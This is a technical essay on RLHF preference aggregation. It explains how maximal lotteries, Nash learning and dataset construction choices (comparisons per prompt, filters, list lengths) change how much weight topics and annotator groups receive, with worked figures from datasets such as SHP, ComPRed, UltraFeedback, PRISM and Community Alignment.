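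In the three-annotator cycle, a model that always wrote A would lose two thirds of the time to one that always wrote C. Without a drift penalty, the solution is to write each response one third of the time. Against an opponent that always writes C, this wins with probability ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ½ = ½, and the same holds for A and B. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) states that, in general, such a solution has a win rate of at least 50% against any other language model.

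Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates the maximal lottery, a voting rule that Kreweras proposed in 1965. Let M(a, b) be the number of voters who prefer option a to option b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery gives each option a probability of winning. It is maximal if the expected value of M(a, b) is zero or higher when a is drawn from it and b from any other lottery. For three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the size of the majority between the other two.

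| Method | Three annotators, equal weight | Annotator 1 at weight 1.5 | Red, blue and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley-Terry score | Tie | A | Red |
| Maximal lottery | 33% A, 33% B, 33% C | 43% A, 14% B, 43% C | Blue |

If one option beats every other, a lottery gives it all the probability, so blue wins with or without green on the list. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such an option exists whenever the preferences contain no cycle. A cycle among weaker responses doesn't change the lottery as long as one response beats them all. Duplicating a response doesn't change the probabilities of the others either. In the example with the copied response, the lottery gives A 42%, B 15% and C 42%, and a copy of C would only share C's 42%.

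Annotator weights still change the lottery's probabilities, but gradually. Raising annotator 1's weight slightly above 1 gives A a slightly higher Bradley-Terry score, and reinforcement learning with a negligible drift penalty would then produce A almost every time. The lottery, by contrast, would stay close to an even split. Raising the weight to 1.5 increases the lottery's probability of C from 33% to 43%, even though C is that annotator's last choice. C gains because the stronger majority for A over B makes B a weaker option, and B is the only response that beats C.

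A stronger drift penalty also makes ordinary reinforcement learning favor the top-scoring response less strongly. If annotator 1 is counted twice, β is 0.5 and the original model wrote the three responses equally often, the trained model would write A 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the result then partly reflects the behavior of the original, unaligned model. They report that, in controlled experiments, their approach followed majorities, handled cycles and ignored irrelevant options better than standard training did.

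Randomness is a drawback when users expect consistent answers. Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which a leader writes a response and a follower, after seeing it, tries to write one that annotators would prefer. In the even cycle, the leader can write A, and the follower answers with C. Further rounds would produce B and then A again, and a user could stop at whichever response they liked. In experiments with models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the follower consistently beat both standard training and Nash learning, while the leader performed about as well as Nash learning. The leader's result is the fairer comparison because the follower starts from a finished response.

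Without a cycle, Nash learning can have the opposite problem of too little variety. If the only two options are A and B and 51% of annotators prefer A, Nash learning without a drift penalty will always produce A. Cai and Zheng prove that generating several responses and letting the user choose may then add almost nothing to the 50% guarantee. They propose a game with more players that keeps the responses varied. A user will then prefer at least one of k responses to any competing model's single response with a probability of at least k/(k + 1), which is 67% for two responses and 75% for three.

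## Which topics gain weight in real preference datasets

A loss summed over pairs gives a topic more weight only if prompts on that topic supply more comparisons than other prompts. This happens in data from public forums, where some questions attract far more replies than others. When developers collect a fixed number of responses per prompt, the differences are smaller and come mostly from filtering and mixing datasets.

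### Questions that attract many replies

Forums are a convenient source of preferences because users post competing replies to the same question and vote on them. Stanford's card for its Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP, 2023) lists 385,563 comparisons from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. Each comparison pairs two comments on one post. The preferred comment must be the newer of the two and have the higher score, since early comments collect votes by being visible for longer.

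The number of comparisons varies widely from post to post. The dataset includes at most 50 comments per post to keep a few popular posts from dominating, but 50 comments can still yield up to 1,225 comparisons. The validation and test sets each contain 5% of every subreddit's posts, but for AskHR, a forum about human resources, the validation set has 641 comparisons and the test set has 395.

AskEngineers supplies 62,888 comparisons, or 16.3% of the total, and AskHistorians supplies 3,541, or 0.9%. The card gives no post counts, so we can't compare these figures with each subreddit's share of prompts. But the team collected at most 7,500 posts per subreddit, so AskEngineers must average at least 8.4 comparisons per post.

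Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, published figures that allow the comparison. Their dataset, ComPRed, has 1.37 million comparisons from 187 subreddits in five topic groups. They set aside a random 2.5% of threads as test prompts, including threads with a single comment, so the test prompts give an estimate of each forum's share of all prompts. From the other threads they kept at most five comparisons each, and only those in which the preferred comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. The shares below are within each topic group:

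| Group | Forum | Share of comparisons | Share of prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | r/history | 15,022 / 28,645 = 52.4% | 199 / 591 = 33.7% | 1.6 |
| History | r/AskHistorians | 5,642 / 28,645 = 19.7% | 274 / 591 = 46.4% | 0.4 |
| Science | r/flying | 22,218 / 160,854 = 13.8% | 251 / 3,013 = 8.3% | 1.7 |
| Science | r/askscience | 11,422 / 160,854 = 7.1% | 324 / 3,013 = 10.8% | 0.7 |
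| Finance | r/personalfinance | 72,335 / 232,306 = 31.1% | 910 / 2,780 = 32.7% | 1.0 |

Even with a cap of five, a prompt from r/history supplies on average 3.7 times as many comparisons as one from AskHistorians. The two forums cover similar questions, but AskHistorians expects detailed answers with cited sources and moderates heavily, so fewer replies probably remain. A reward model trained on the history data with a pair-summed loss would learn mostly from r/history, which has looser standards, even though AskHistorians has more prompts.

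The differences partly cancel out within broad topics. The science forums together have 16.3% of ComPRed's prompts and 11.7% of its comparisons, while the forums on gender and sexuality have 49.6% of the prompts and 51.6% of the comparisons.

A prompt-averaged loss would not fully restore the prompt shares, because a prompt with no usable comparisons has no influence under either loss. The 274 test prompts from AskHistorians yielded 148 comparisons, so at least 46% of the prompts yielded none.

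The rules for collecting data can affect a forum's weight as much as its users' habits do. AskEngineers has 4.1 times as many comparisons as AskScience in SHP, but slightly fewer in ComPRed (10,908 against 11,422). Both datasets draw on Reddit, but they differ in how they select posts, the vote margin they require and their caps.

### Caps on Stack Exchange data

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They found that posts typically have fewer than six replies and that most have only one, which leaves nothing to compare, so those posts drop out. From each remaining post they randomly drew two replies with different net votes, so a question with five answers counted no more than one with two.

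Hugging Face's ready-made dataset, *StackExchange Paired*, keeps up to ten comparisons per question. Five answers yield ten comparisons, so the cap affects only questions with more than five answers. A question with five answers still has ten times the weight of a question with two, which yields one comparison. Hugging Face also shuffles all the comparisons together, as OpenAI did at first with InstructGPT's. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), which drew on 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, instead describes putting all of a question's comparisons in the same batch.

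A developer can also fix the number of comparisons per topic. *PrefPalette* (2025) describes a dataset of 6.8 million comparisons, with 10,000 from each of 680 subreddits. Every subreddit has the same weight regardless of its size or how many replies its posts attract, though popular posts can still count for more within a subreddit.

### Datasets with a fixed number of responses

OpenAssistant is a set of conversations in which volunteers wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Each conversation is a tree that branches where several volunteers replied to the same message. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) gives settings of at most two replies per message and a target of nine messages per tree. A tree can reach nine messages with one opening prompt, two replies to it, one follow-up to each reply and two replies to each follow-up (1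 + 2 + 2 + 4). Three of the user messages in this tree have two assistant replies each, so it yields three comparisons.

The OpenAssistant platform also steered volunteers toward messages with fewer than two replies, which evened out the reply counts. The completed trees average 8.4 messages, close to the target. But the settings changed during collection, so not every tree followed this pattern. The printed formula for the reward model's loss divides by the number of pairs in the same place as InstructGPT's.

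UltraFeedback has four responses to every prompt, written by models drawn at random from a pool of 17. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports 255,864 responses, which implies 63,966 prompts and up to 383,796 comparisons, or six per prompt. The all-pairs version that RLHFlow lists has only 267,416 comparisons, or 4.2 per prompt. Ties in GPT-4's scores for the responses probably explain most of the shortfall. If three of the four responses have the same score, only three comparisons remain. An easy question that most models answer equally well therefore has less weight than a difficult one.

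The next table compares the datasets. They include Nectar, for which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt, and CheemsPreference, the Chinese training data from *Cheems*.

| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Comparisons per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | Up to 50 collected | All that qualify |
| ComPRed | Varies | At most 5 |
| *StackExchange Paired* | Varies | At most 10 |
| WorldPM's Stack Exchange data | Usually fewer than 6 | 1 |
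| OpenAssistant, published settings | At most 2 | At most 1 |
| UltraFeedback, all pairs | 4 | 4.2 on average |
| UltraFeedback, one pair per prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Nectar, all pairs | 7 | At most 21 |
| CheemsPreference, AI-labeled part | 5.3 on average | 11.9 on average |

A fixed number of responses per prompt no longer keeps topics from gaining or losing weight when a developer mixes datasets that use different numbers. The AI-labeled part of CheemsPreference has 27,861 prompts and 332,370 comparisons. Combined with UltraFeedback, it would supply about 30% of the prompts. It would supply 55% of the comparisons if the developer used all of UltraFeedback's pairs, and 84% with the version that has one pair per prompt. With the one-pair version, Chinese instructions would dominate a loss summed over pairs only because the developer had reduced UltraFeedback to single pairs and not CheemsPreference.

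*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used an early mixture of this kind, with 5.8 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits. Training made one pass over each source, so Stack Exchange had about 70% of the weight because it had about 70% of the pairs. The Wikipedia pairs came from reverted edits, with one pair for each section an edit had changed, so an edit to several sections counted several times.

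### Keeping one pair per prompt

Many developers avoid unequal weights by keeping only one comparison from each ranking. The usual version of UltraFeedback pairs the highest-scoring response with one of the other three, chosen at random. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) credits this rule to Tunstall and colleagues. Pairing the best response with the worst also gives each prompt equal weight, but it exaggerates the gaps between scores, as shown earlier.

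These rules also affect which models appear in the comparisons. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) collected seven models' responses to prompts in 62 languages and kept the best and worst. GPT-4 produced more of the best responses than any other model, while Starling and GPT-3.5 produced most of the worst. A model trained on such pairs may learn to imitate one model's style and avoid another's, regardless of topic.

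*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares pairing rules under several training methods. With DPO, randomly chosen pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.046, and UltraFeedback's original pairs raised it by 0.036. The original pairs did better with two related methods, raising the score by 0.135 versus 0.123 with IPO and by 0.181 versus 0.166 with SimPO. The random pairs reused UltraFeedback's prompts but not its responses, so the datasets differed in more than the pairing rule. Still, the better choice of pairs changed with the training method, which suggests that no rule is best for every method.

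### Filters that change the mix of topics

Filters usually aim to remove unreliable comparisons, but they remove more from some kinds of prompts than from others. Devine had GPT-4 rank each set of seven responses five times. Only 8.4% of the responses that came first in one ranking came first in all five, and 20.2% of those that came last were always last. Devine then measured how well the five rankings for each prompt agreed and trained models on all 2,714 prompts or on the 75%, 50% or 25% with the most agreement. Training on the half with the most agreement matched or beat training on all the prompts in five of the six languages tested.

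Devine's explanation for the disagreement implies that filtering changes the mix of topics. If three models answer "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" in slightly different words, even a careful judge will order them almost arbitrarily. An agreement filter would tend to remove such questions and keep those on which the models clearly differ in quality. We therefore can't tell from the result whether the filtered dataset was more useful because its labels were more reliable or because its prompts were different. Devine had also dropped prompts with any response longer than 2,048 tokens, which probably removed more requests for long texts than for short facts.

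OpenAssistant has no comparable filter. Three volunteers ranked the replies to a message, and the team merged their rankings with a voting method that favors the strongest majorities. A 2-to-1 preference between two replies therefore has the same weight in training as a unanimous one.

In the *Cheems* benchmark, every prompt has five responses and therefore ten possible comparisons, but disagreement and ties reduce that number. Different annotators compared overlapping groups of three responses, and an algorithm merged any responses whose preferences formed a cycle, which removed the comparisons between them. An average of 6.8 comparisons remained per prompt from public datasets and 7.3 per instruction from real users. As a result, the public prompts are 46.0% of all prompts (1,146 of 2,492) but supply 44.5% of the comparisons (7,838 of 17,600). This change is small compared with the differences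 between forums.

Two of the filters behind CheemsPreference could affect topics more. One removes responses that are unusually long or contain too many non-Chinese symbols. The team accepted that it would be less accurate for mathematics and code in order to catch as many bad responses as possible. If it wrongly removes two of five responses to a coding question, the number of comparisons falls from ten to three.

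The other filter corrects for judges' preference for long responses. It splits the comparisons by whether the longer or the shorter response won, then discards comparisons from the larger group until the two groups are the same size. If the longer response wins 70% of comparisons overall, the filter keeps three sevenths of the comparisons it won and all of those it lost. A topic on which longer responses win 90% of the time keeps 49% of its comparisons, while a topic on which they win half the time keeps 71%. Topics that call for detail would lose weight even if annotators were right to prefer the longer responses.

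Developers who use forum data often require a clear margin in votes, which removes questions with several equally popular answers. Stanford's card recommends considering such a margin and limiting the number of comparisons from each post. In its example, a model trained on cooking questions became more accurate on most test comparisons when its training data was limited to comparisons with at least a 2-to-1 score ratio, with at most five per post. The example applied both limits at once, so it doesn't show which one helped.

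Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on Stack Exchange comparisons with different gaps in votes and found no consistent benefit from larger gaps. Compared with a gap of 1 or 2 votes, a gap of 6 to 10 gave a higher score on one general benchmark, RewardBench (85.5 versus 79.9), but a lower score on another, RM-Bench (73.2 versus 75.2). Filtering by votes may therefore change the mix of questions without improving the reward model.

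### More prompts or more responses

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between covering more prompts and collecting more responses to each. Suppose annotators can read 36,000 responses. The last column uses the earlier measure of information, which assumes equally good responses and a single preference that applies to every prompt:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Comparisons | Information, in units of v |
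|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 54,000 | 17,250 |
| 9 | 4,000 | 144,000 | 24,700 |

By this measure, rankings of nine are 2.7 times as informative as pairs for the same amount of reading. But more responses to one prompt can't show how preferences differ on other prompts. If the true effect of a feature varies between prompts with a standard deviation of τ, and v is 1, the variance of the estimated average effect is roughly

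variance = (k / total responses) × (τ² + 1/(k − H_k))

The first term in the second bracket is the variation between prompts, which only more prompts can average out. The second term is the noise in one ranking, which shrinks as the ranking gets longer. Of the three lengths in the table, nine is best if τ is below about 0.35, four is best between 0.35 and about 1, and two is best above that. The formula is only approximate when effects are large, but it shows why long rankings suit preferences that hold across most prompts, such as a dislike of nonsense, and short rankings suit preferences that depend on the topic.

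In *Scaling Data Diversity* (2024), Song and colleagues found that, with a limited number of samples to label, more responses to fewer prompts worked better than more prompts with fewer responses. Performance also rose with a measure of prompt diversity, so a developer who uses fewer prompts should choose varied ones.

The later listwise experiments by Tang and Feng and by Wu and colleagues showed no reliable gain from longer rankings. They kept the same prompts, so they didn't test whether a developer would do better to collect shorter rankings and spend the savings on new prompts.

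### Evidence on behavior by topic

No published study appears to isolate how topics' shares of the pairs affect a model's behavior on each topic. Wang and colleagues ran the closest experiment, using Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network. Its questions carry tags such as "java" or "pointers", and a few common tags dominate. The team trained one reward model on the natural mix and another on a mix with more questions from the rare tags. The second model's scores on five general benchmarks differed from the first's by between −1.3 and +1.5 points, with no consistent direction.

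They also trained models on only the mathematics site, only Stack Overflow, or only the other sites. On every benchmark, all three scored within 2.5 points of a model trained on the full mix. The choice of forum mattered much more. On the RMB benchmark, a model trained on Stack Exchange scored 76.7 and one trained on Reddit scored 59.5. The team concluded that human preferences do not depend on the domain and that users of the same forum reward similar things in any discussion.

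If that were generally true, a topic's share of the pairs would hardly matter, because every topic would teach the same preferences. But the benchmarks measure general abilities on which most people agree, such as recognizing a correct answer. They might not show whether a model had become more cautious about health or less careful about citing sources in history.

Other evidence points to differences between topics. According to Stanford's card, a model trained on one subreddit predicts preferences poorly on an unrelated one, such as when it is trained on cooking and tested on cars. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained language models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, divided by prompt source, and each source produced the best results in at least one category of tests. But that experiment replaced the prompts entirely, while changing the loss would only affect how much each prompt counts.

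Kumar and colleagues tested whether a reward model predicts votes better when given the post's subreddit. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 65.2% on history and from 63.3% to 64.5% on gender and sexuality, but only from 66.1% to 66.2% on science. These small gains could mean that communities mostly agree, or that the model can usually infer the community from the post. If the model can infer the community, the weights would matter less, as in the version of the caution example where the model takes the topic as an input. When the team trained language models on the same data, giving them the wrong subreddit's name made their responses worse, so at least some preferences differ between communities.

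ComPRed would also suit a direct test, since it labels every comparison with its forum. A developer could train two reward models on the same comparisons in the same order, one with equal weight per comparison and one with equal weight per prompt. Each reward model would then be used to train a language model. If pair share affects behavior, the two language models should differ most on questions like those in the history group, for example in how often they cite sources.

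## Whose judgments gain weight

An annotator group's pair share depends on how many people it has, how much each of them annotates and how long their lists are. For full rankings without ties, a group contributes

comparisons = members × prompts ranked per member × k(k−1)/2

and its pair share is this number divided by the total for all groups. Suppose a developer hires two groups of 100 people, and each person ranks ten prompts. One group ranks four responses per prompt. The other ranks seven, perhaps because more models can write in its language. The groups produce 6,000 and 21,000 comparisons, so they hold 22% and 78% of the data, although they have equally many people and rank equally many prompts.

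Converting rankings into pairs creates a factor of 3.5 here. Plain differences in how much people annotate can be larger, and they can pull the other way. The table gives the share of the group with short lists:

| Prompts ranked by each member | Pair-summed loss | Prompt-averaged loss | Equal weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in both groups | 22% | 50% | 50% |
| 35 with short lists, 20 with long ones | 33% | 64% | 50% |
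| 100 with short lists, 10 with long ones | 74% | 91% | 50% |

In the middle row, everyone reads 140 responses. The prompt-averaged loss removes the effect of list length but not the effect of how many prompts each annotator ranks. In the bottom row, this loss makes the imbalance worse, because the long lists had partly made up for the small number of prompts.

A large reward model can avoid some effects of topic weights because its input includes the prompt, but that input normally doesn't identify who judged the responses. If the short-list group prefers the more cautious response 70% of the time and the long-list group prefers it 30% of the time, caution gets a score of zero under equal weights and −0.45 under the pair-summed loss. Adding parameters won't change this if both groups judge the same kinds of prompts.

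### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI found InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, who ranked responses to an average of about 830 prompts each, through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues selected them with a test of how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful responses. The team also limited each customer to 200 prompts, but this did not limit how many rankings each contractor could contribute.

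The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To check whether the reward model had merely learned their individual tastes, the team split them into five groups, trained the model on rankings from four and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, against 72.4% on people whose rankings were in the training data. This loss of 2.8 points is modest because, ignoring ties, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that even a model that always picked the more popular response would be right only 73% to 84% of the time.

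But the held-out contractors had passed the same screening test as the others. OpenAI also recruited annotators who had not taken it, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the contractors did. These annotators came from the same vendors, though, and people can easily agree on preferring InstructGPT to a model with no preference training. The team described the result as alignment to a specific group of people, mostly its contractors and researchers.

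### PRISM

Researchers designed later datasets to include more kinds of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. The full pool still skewed white, Western and educated.

Each participant was to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses to every further prompt.

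An opening prompt therefore yields up to six comparisons and a follow-up at most one. Opening prompts are 29% of the 27,172 prompts in PRISM but can supply about 71% of the comparisons. This narrows the differences in weight between people. A two-prompt conversation yields up to 7 comparisons and a ten-prompt conversation up to 15, about twice as many. Under a prompt-averaged loss, the long conversation would count five times as much as the short one.

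Participants from different regions disagreed about the models. Compared with the overall ranking of 21 models, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States, Llama 7B ranked seven lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven higher in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. Background had some effect on what people asked about, but Kirk and colleagues found that 84% of the clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them. A reward model could seldom predict an annotator's background from the prompt.

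The team also simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. The population was generally worse off when 100 American men chose than when 100 people from the representative sample did. When 100 white participants chose, the average result was slightly better than with the representative sample, but non-white participants were worse off. The most popular model was the top choice of only 45% of the Americans who saw it alongside others.

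### Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset called Community Alignment. Its 3,603 annotators live in India (1,192), Brazil (703), the United States (672), Italy (531) and France (505). Annotators picked the best of four responses at every turn of a conversation. Each of the 233,319 choices implies three comparisons, so splitting the choices into pairs can't change any annotator's share of the data.

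Annotators' judgments can gain weight when they complete more conversations. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, almost ten times as many. That ratio is larger than the one between rankings of different lengths, since a ranking of nine responses produces six times as many pairwise comparisons as a ranking of four.

Recruiting a balanced group was difficult. The Indian sample was 69% male and 74% under 35. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The team could balance age, gender and ethnicity only by selecting a subset of 2,215 people, which leaves out 39% of the annotators. It gave up on balancing education.

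Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries. Respondents chose among a model's default answer and three answers written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Choices among the other three answers varied little between countries but widely within each one, so giving every country equal weight would change little on these values.

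Changing the weights cannot recover a preference for responses that no model wrote. When the researchers sampled four responses in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers then had an AI judge relabel PRISM, always preferring the more traditional response, which amounts to giving one group all the weight. After DPO on PRISM's original responses, an 8-billion-parameter model gave the more traditional answer in only 56% of comparisons with its starting version. After training on the more diverse responses, it did so in 81%.

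### What pooling does to disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The link it finds between pooled training and the Borda count applies to every kind of hidden context.

Their example is a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training removes the information that low-income users need most. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and each of them loses one unit of value when the chatbot shows the information, while each low-income user gains ten. Showing it adds an average of 1.2 units per user, but it loses 80% of comparisons and scores 1.39 points below the alternative.

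List length could reverse this. If low-income users ranked nine responses at a time and the others four, the low-income users would supply 60% of the comparisons, and the grant information would score higher. That would be luck, since list length is unrelated to how much the user has at stake. The comparisons don't record the stakes either, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

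Their own method, distributional preference learning, at least detects the disagreement. It gives each response a range of scores, described in the simplest version by a mean and a spread:

P(A beats B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If annotators are divided over a response whatever it is compared with, a large spread fits the data best. r² is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the means, and it falls when hidden context matters more.

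The researchers tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

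The hidden context in this experiment was the criterion annotators applied, not who they were. The same pessimistic rule can do harm when the disagreements are between people. It would also suppress the Pell Grant information, because most users mildly dislike it.

How far can pooled training fall short of what would satisfy people on average? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer this for the worst case. Each user in their model values responses on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses between two of them with probability σ(b × difference in value), so a larger b means more reliable choices. They divide the best achievable average value by the average value that training delivers. With unlimited data and no drift penalty, this ratio is at worst

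(b/2) × (1 + e^−b) / (1 − e^−b)

for Nash learning, and no method can guarantee better if each user makes a single comparison. With b = 5 the ratio is 2.53, so Nash learning is certain to deliver only 39% of the best average value. Standard training can do about half as well as that when b is large. Once a limit on drift applies, its worst case grows exponentially with b, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same.

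Real populations are probably much less extreme than these worst cases. But Gölz and colleagues assume that every user supplies the same number of comparisons. When the numbers differ, pooled training in effect fits a population in which the busiest annotators appear many times, and any resulting error adds to the error already calculated.

### Equal weight for each person

The most direct remedy averages the loss over each person's comparisons before adding people together:

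loss = the sum, over all people i, of w(i) × (average loss of person i's comparisons)

If every w(i) equals 1, all annotators count equally, regardless of how many rankings they gave or how long those rankings were. To make the annotators' weights match a population, a developer can set w(i) for each annotator to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotators.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied this loss to 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 people, extracted from PRISM. They weighted each person by their chance of selection in a lottery of the kind used to choose citizens' assemblies. The lottery draws panels of 145 people who roughly match American adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education, and it makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible. They also trained a model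 on a single panel from the lottery.

An AI judge ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions using principles that a representative group of about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained with the weighted loss beat the one trained with ordinary DPO on all the comparisons 52.0% of the time (confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The model trained on one panel, with a tenth of the data, beat that DPO model 61.8% of the time.

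The panel's large advantage is puzzling, because the weighted loss equals the average of the panel loss over all the panels that the lottery could draw. Representation alone therefore can't easily explain the difference. To keep the number of updates equal, training passed over the panel's data about 20 times and the full dataset twice. Sana and colleagues found the same order in shorter runs, with slightly smaller gaps, but they drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky one. The 52.0% is the better estimate of what weighting achieves.

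Even that figure combines two changes, since the weighted run both equalized how much each person contributed and adjusted for demographics. A run with equal weight per person and no demographic adjustment would have separated their effects. With equal weight per person, an opening prompt in PRISM still counts up to six times as much as a follow-up by the same person.

This experiment comes closest to testing how converting rankings into pairs affects annotator groups, but it doesn't isolate that effect. The studies of PRISM and Community Alignment concern who annotates and which responses they see. OpenAI's test held out annotators, and the theory of hidden context concerns disagreement under any weights. None of them measured what happens when different groups rank lists of different lengths. The 22% and 78% in the opening example follow from arithmetic, but their effect on a trained model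 is unknown.

The effect of giving prolific annotators more weight may often be small. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated averages for categories of cases twice, first counting every pair equally and then counting every annotator equally. The results differed by less than one point in each category. These averages summarize annotation data, not trained models, but they show that prolific annotators do not always judge differently from everyone else.

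Giving each person equal weight also makes the estimates less precise. In the opening example, if all comparisons were independent, giving both groups the same weight would make the 27,000 comparisons only as informative as about 18,700 equally weighted ones. The number of comparisons can vary far more between individuals than between the two groups. The busiest annotator in Community Alignment made roughly 640 choices, so each choice by someone who made only two would count about 320 times as much as one of theirs. If the person who made two choices was careless, the model would learn mostly noise from them. Dividing each choice's weight by the square root of the annotator's number of choices, rather than by the number itself, would reduce the ratio to about 18 but leave busy annotators with more influence.

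### Worst-off groups and proportional shares

Max-min training maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied group rather than the average. Suppose one model satisfies 90% of a large group and 20% of a small one, while another satisfies 70% and 60%. If the large group is nine tenths of the population, the models satisfy 83% and 69% of people overall. A developer using max-min training would choose the second model, which lowers overall satisfaction by 14 points but raises the small group's from 20% to 60%. A group's share of the pairs no longer affects the goal, but it still determines how precisely the developer can estimate what that group wants, and the smallest group often has the least data.

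Group-robust training repeatedly raises the weight of whichever group the model predicts worst, which can give careless annotators more weight. A group that chooses at random has a loss of at least 0.693 per comparison, while a group whose choices all follow 73-to-27 odds can have a loss as low as 0.582. Even a perfect model would predict the random group worse, so training would keep raising that group's weight.

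Both methods require developers to know which group each annotator belongs to, and they often don't. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that infers group sizes from the comparisons. It defines a group as everyone who likes the same response best, and aims for the model to give that response with a probability at least roughly proportional to the group's size. Standard training and Nash learning both fail to do this when a vote is close, as in the earlier example with 51% for A.

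The inference works because everyone who likes A best prefers A to each alternative, so the share of people who like A best can't be larger than A's lowest win rate. In the earlier cycle with three annotators, every response has a lowest win rate of one third. The three shares must add up to one, so each must be one third. Often the comparisons fit more than one combination of shares. If every pair among A, B and C is tied, each response may be the favorite of a third of the people, or half may like A best and half C. Kim and colleagues therefore work with every combination of shares that fits the comparisons.

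Their method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, a problem with the Borda count. But it takes the win rates in the data as given. If two equally large groups with opposite tastes provide 22% and 78% of the comparisons on one kind of question, the method would treat them as 22% and 78% of the population.

Proportional answers also disappoint more people in any single conversation. With a 60–40 split, always giving the majority's favorite satisfies 60% of users. Giving each favorite in proportion to its support satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, although the minority gets its favorite 40% of the time instead of never. Showing several responses avoids this trade-off if users are willing to read them, but the model has to generate each one. Cai and Zheng show that a model with their guarantee for two responses must sometimes offer any response that more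 than a third of people like best. With three responses, the threshold falls to a quarter.

### Equal weight is also a choice

Weighting all annotators equally makes the result depend on whom the developer recruited, so it isn't a neutral choice. In Community Alignment, it gives India 33% of the weight, because 33% of the annotators live there. Equal weight per country would give India 20%, and weighting by national population would give it about two thirds. A developer could defend any of these figures, and the loss function doesn't determine which is right.

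How much weight each annotator should get also depends on what is being judged. When annotators judge whether a medical answer is correct, their judgments are evidence about a fact, so better judges should count for more. If two people judge independently and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, the most accurate way to combine their votes gives the better judge 5.4 times the weight. When annotators judge whether a eulogy should mention religion, nobody is more accurate than anyone else, and equal weight is much easier to defend. One dataset often contains both kinds of question, so a single weight per person will suit only some of the questions.

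*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers select annotators and combine their judgments in very different ways, often giving partial reasons or none. Developers can at least keep the option of changing how annotators are weighted by storing an annotator identifier and the length of the original list with every comparison. The common training formats require neither, and once a script has split the rankings into anonymous pairs, nobody can reweight them by person.
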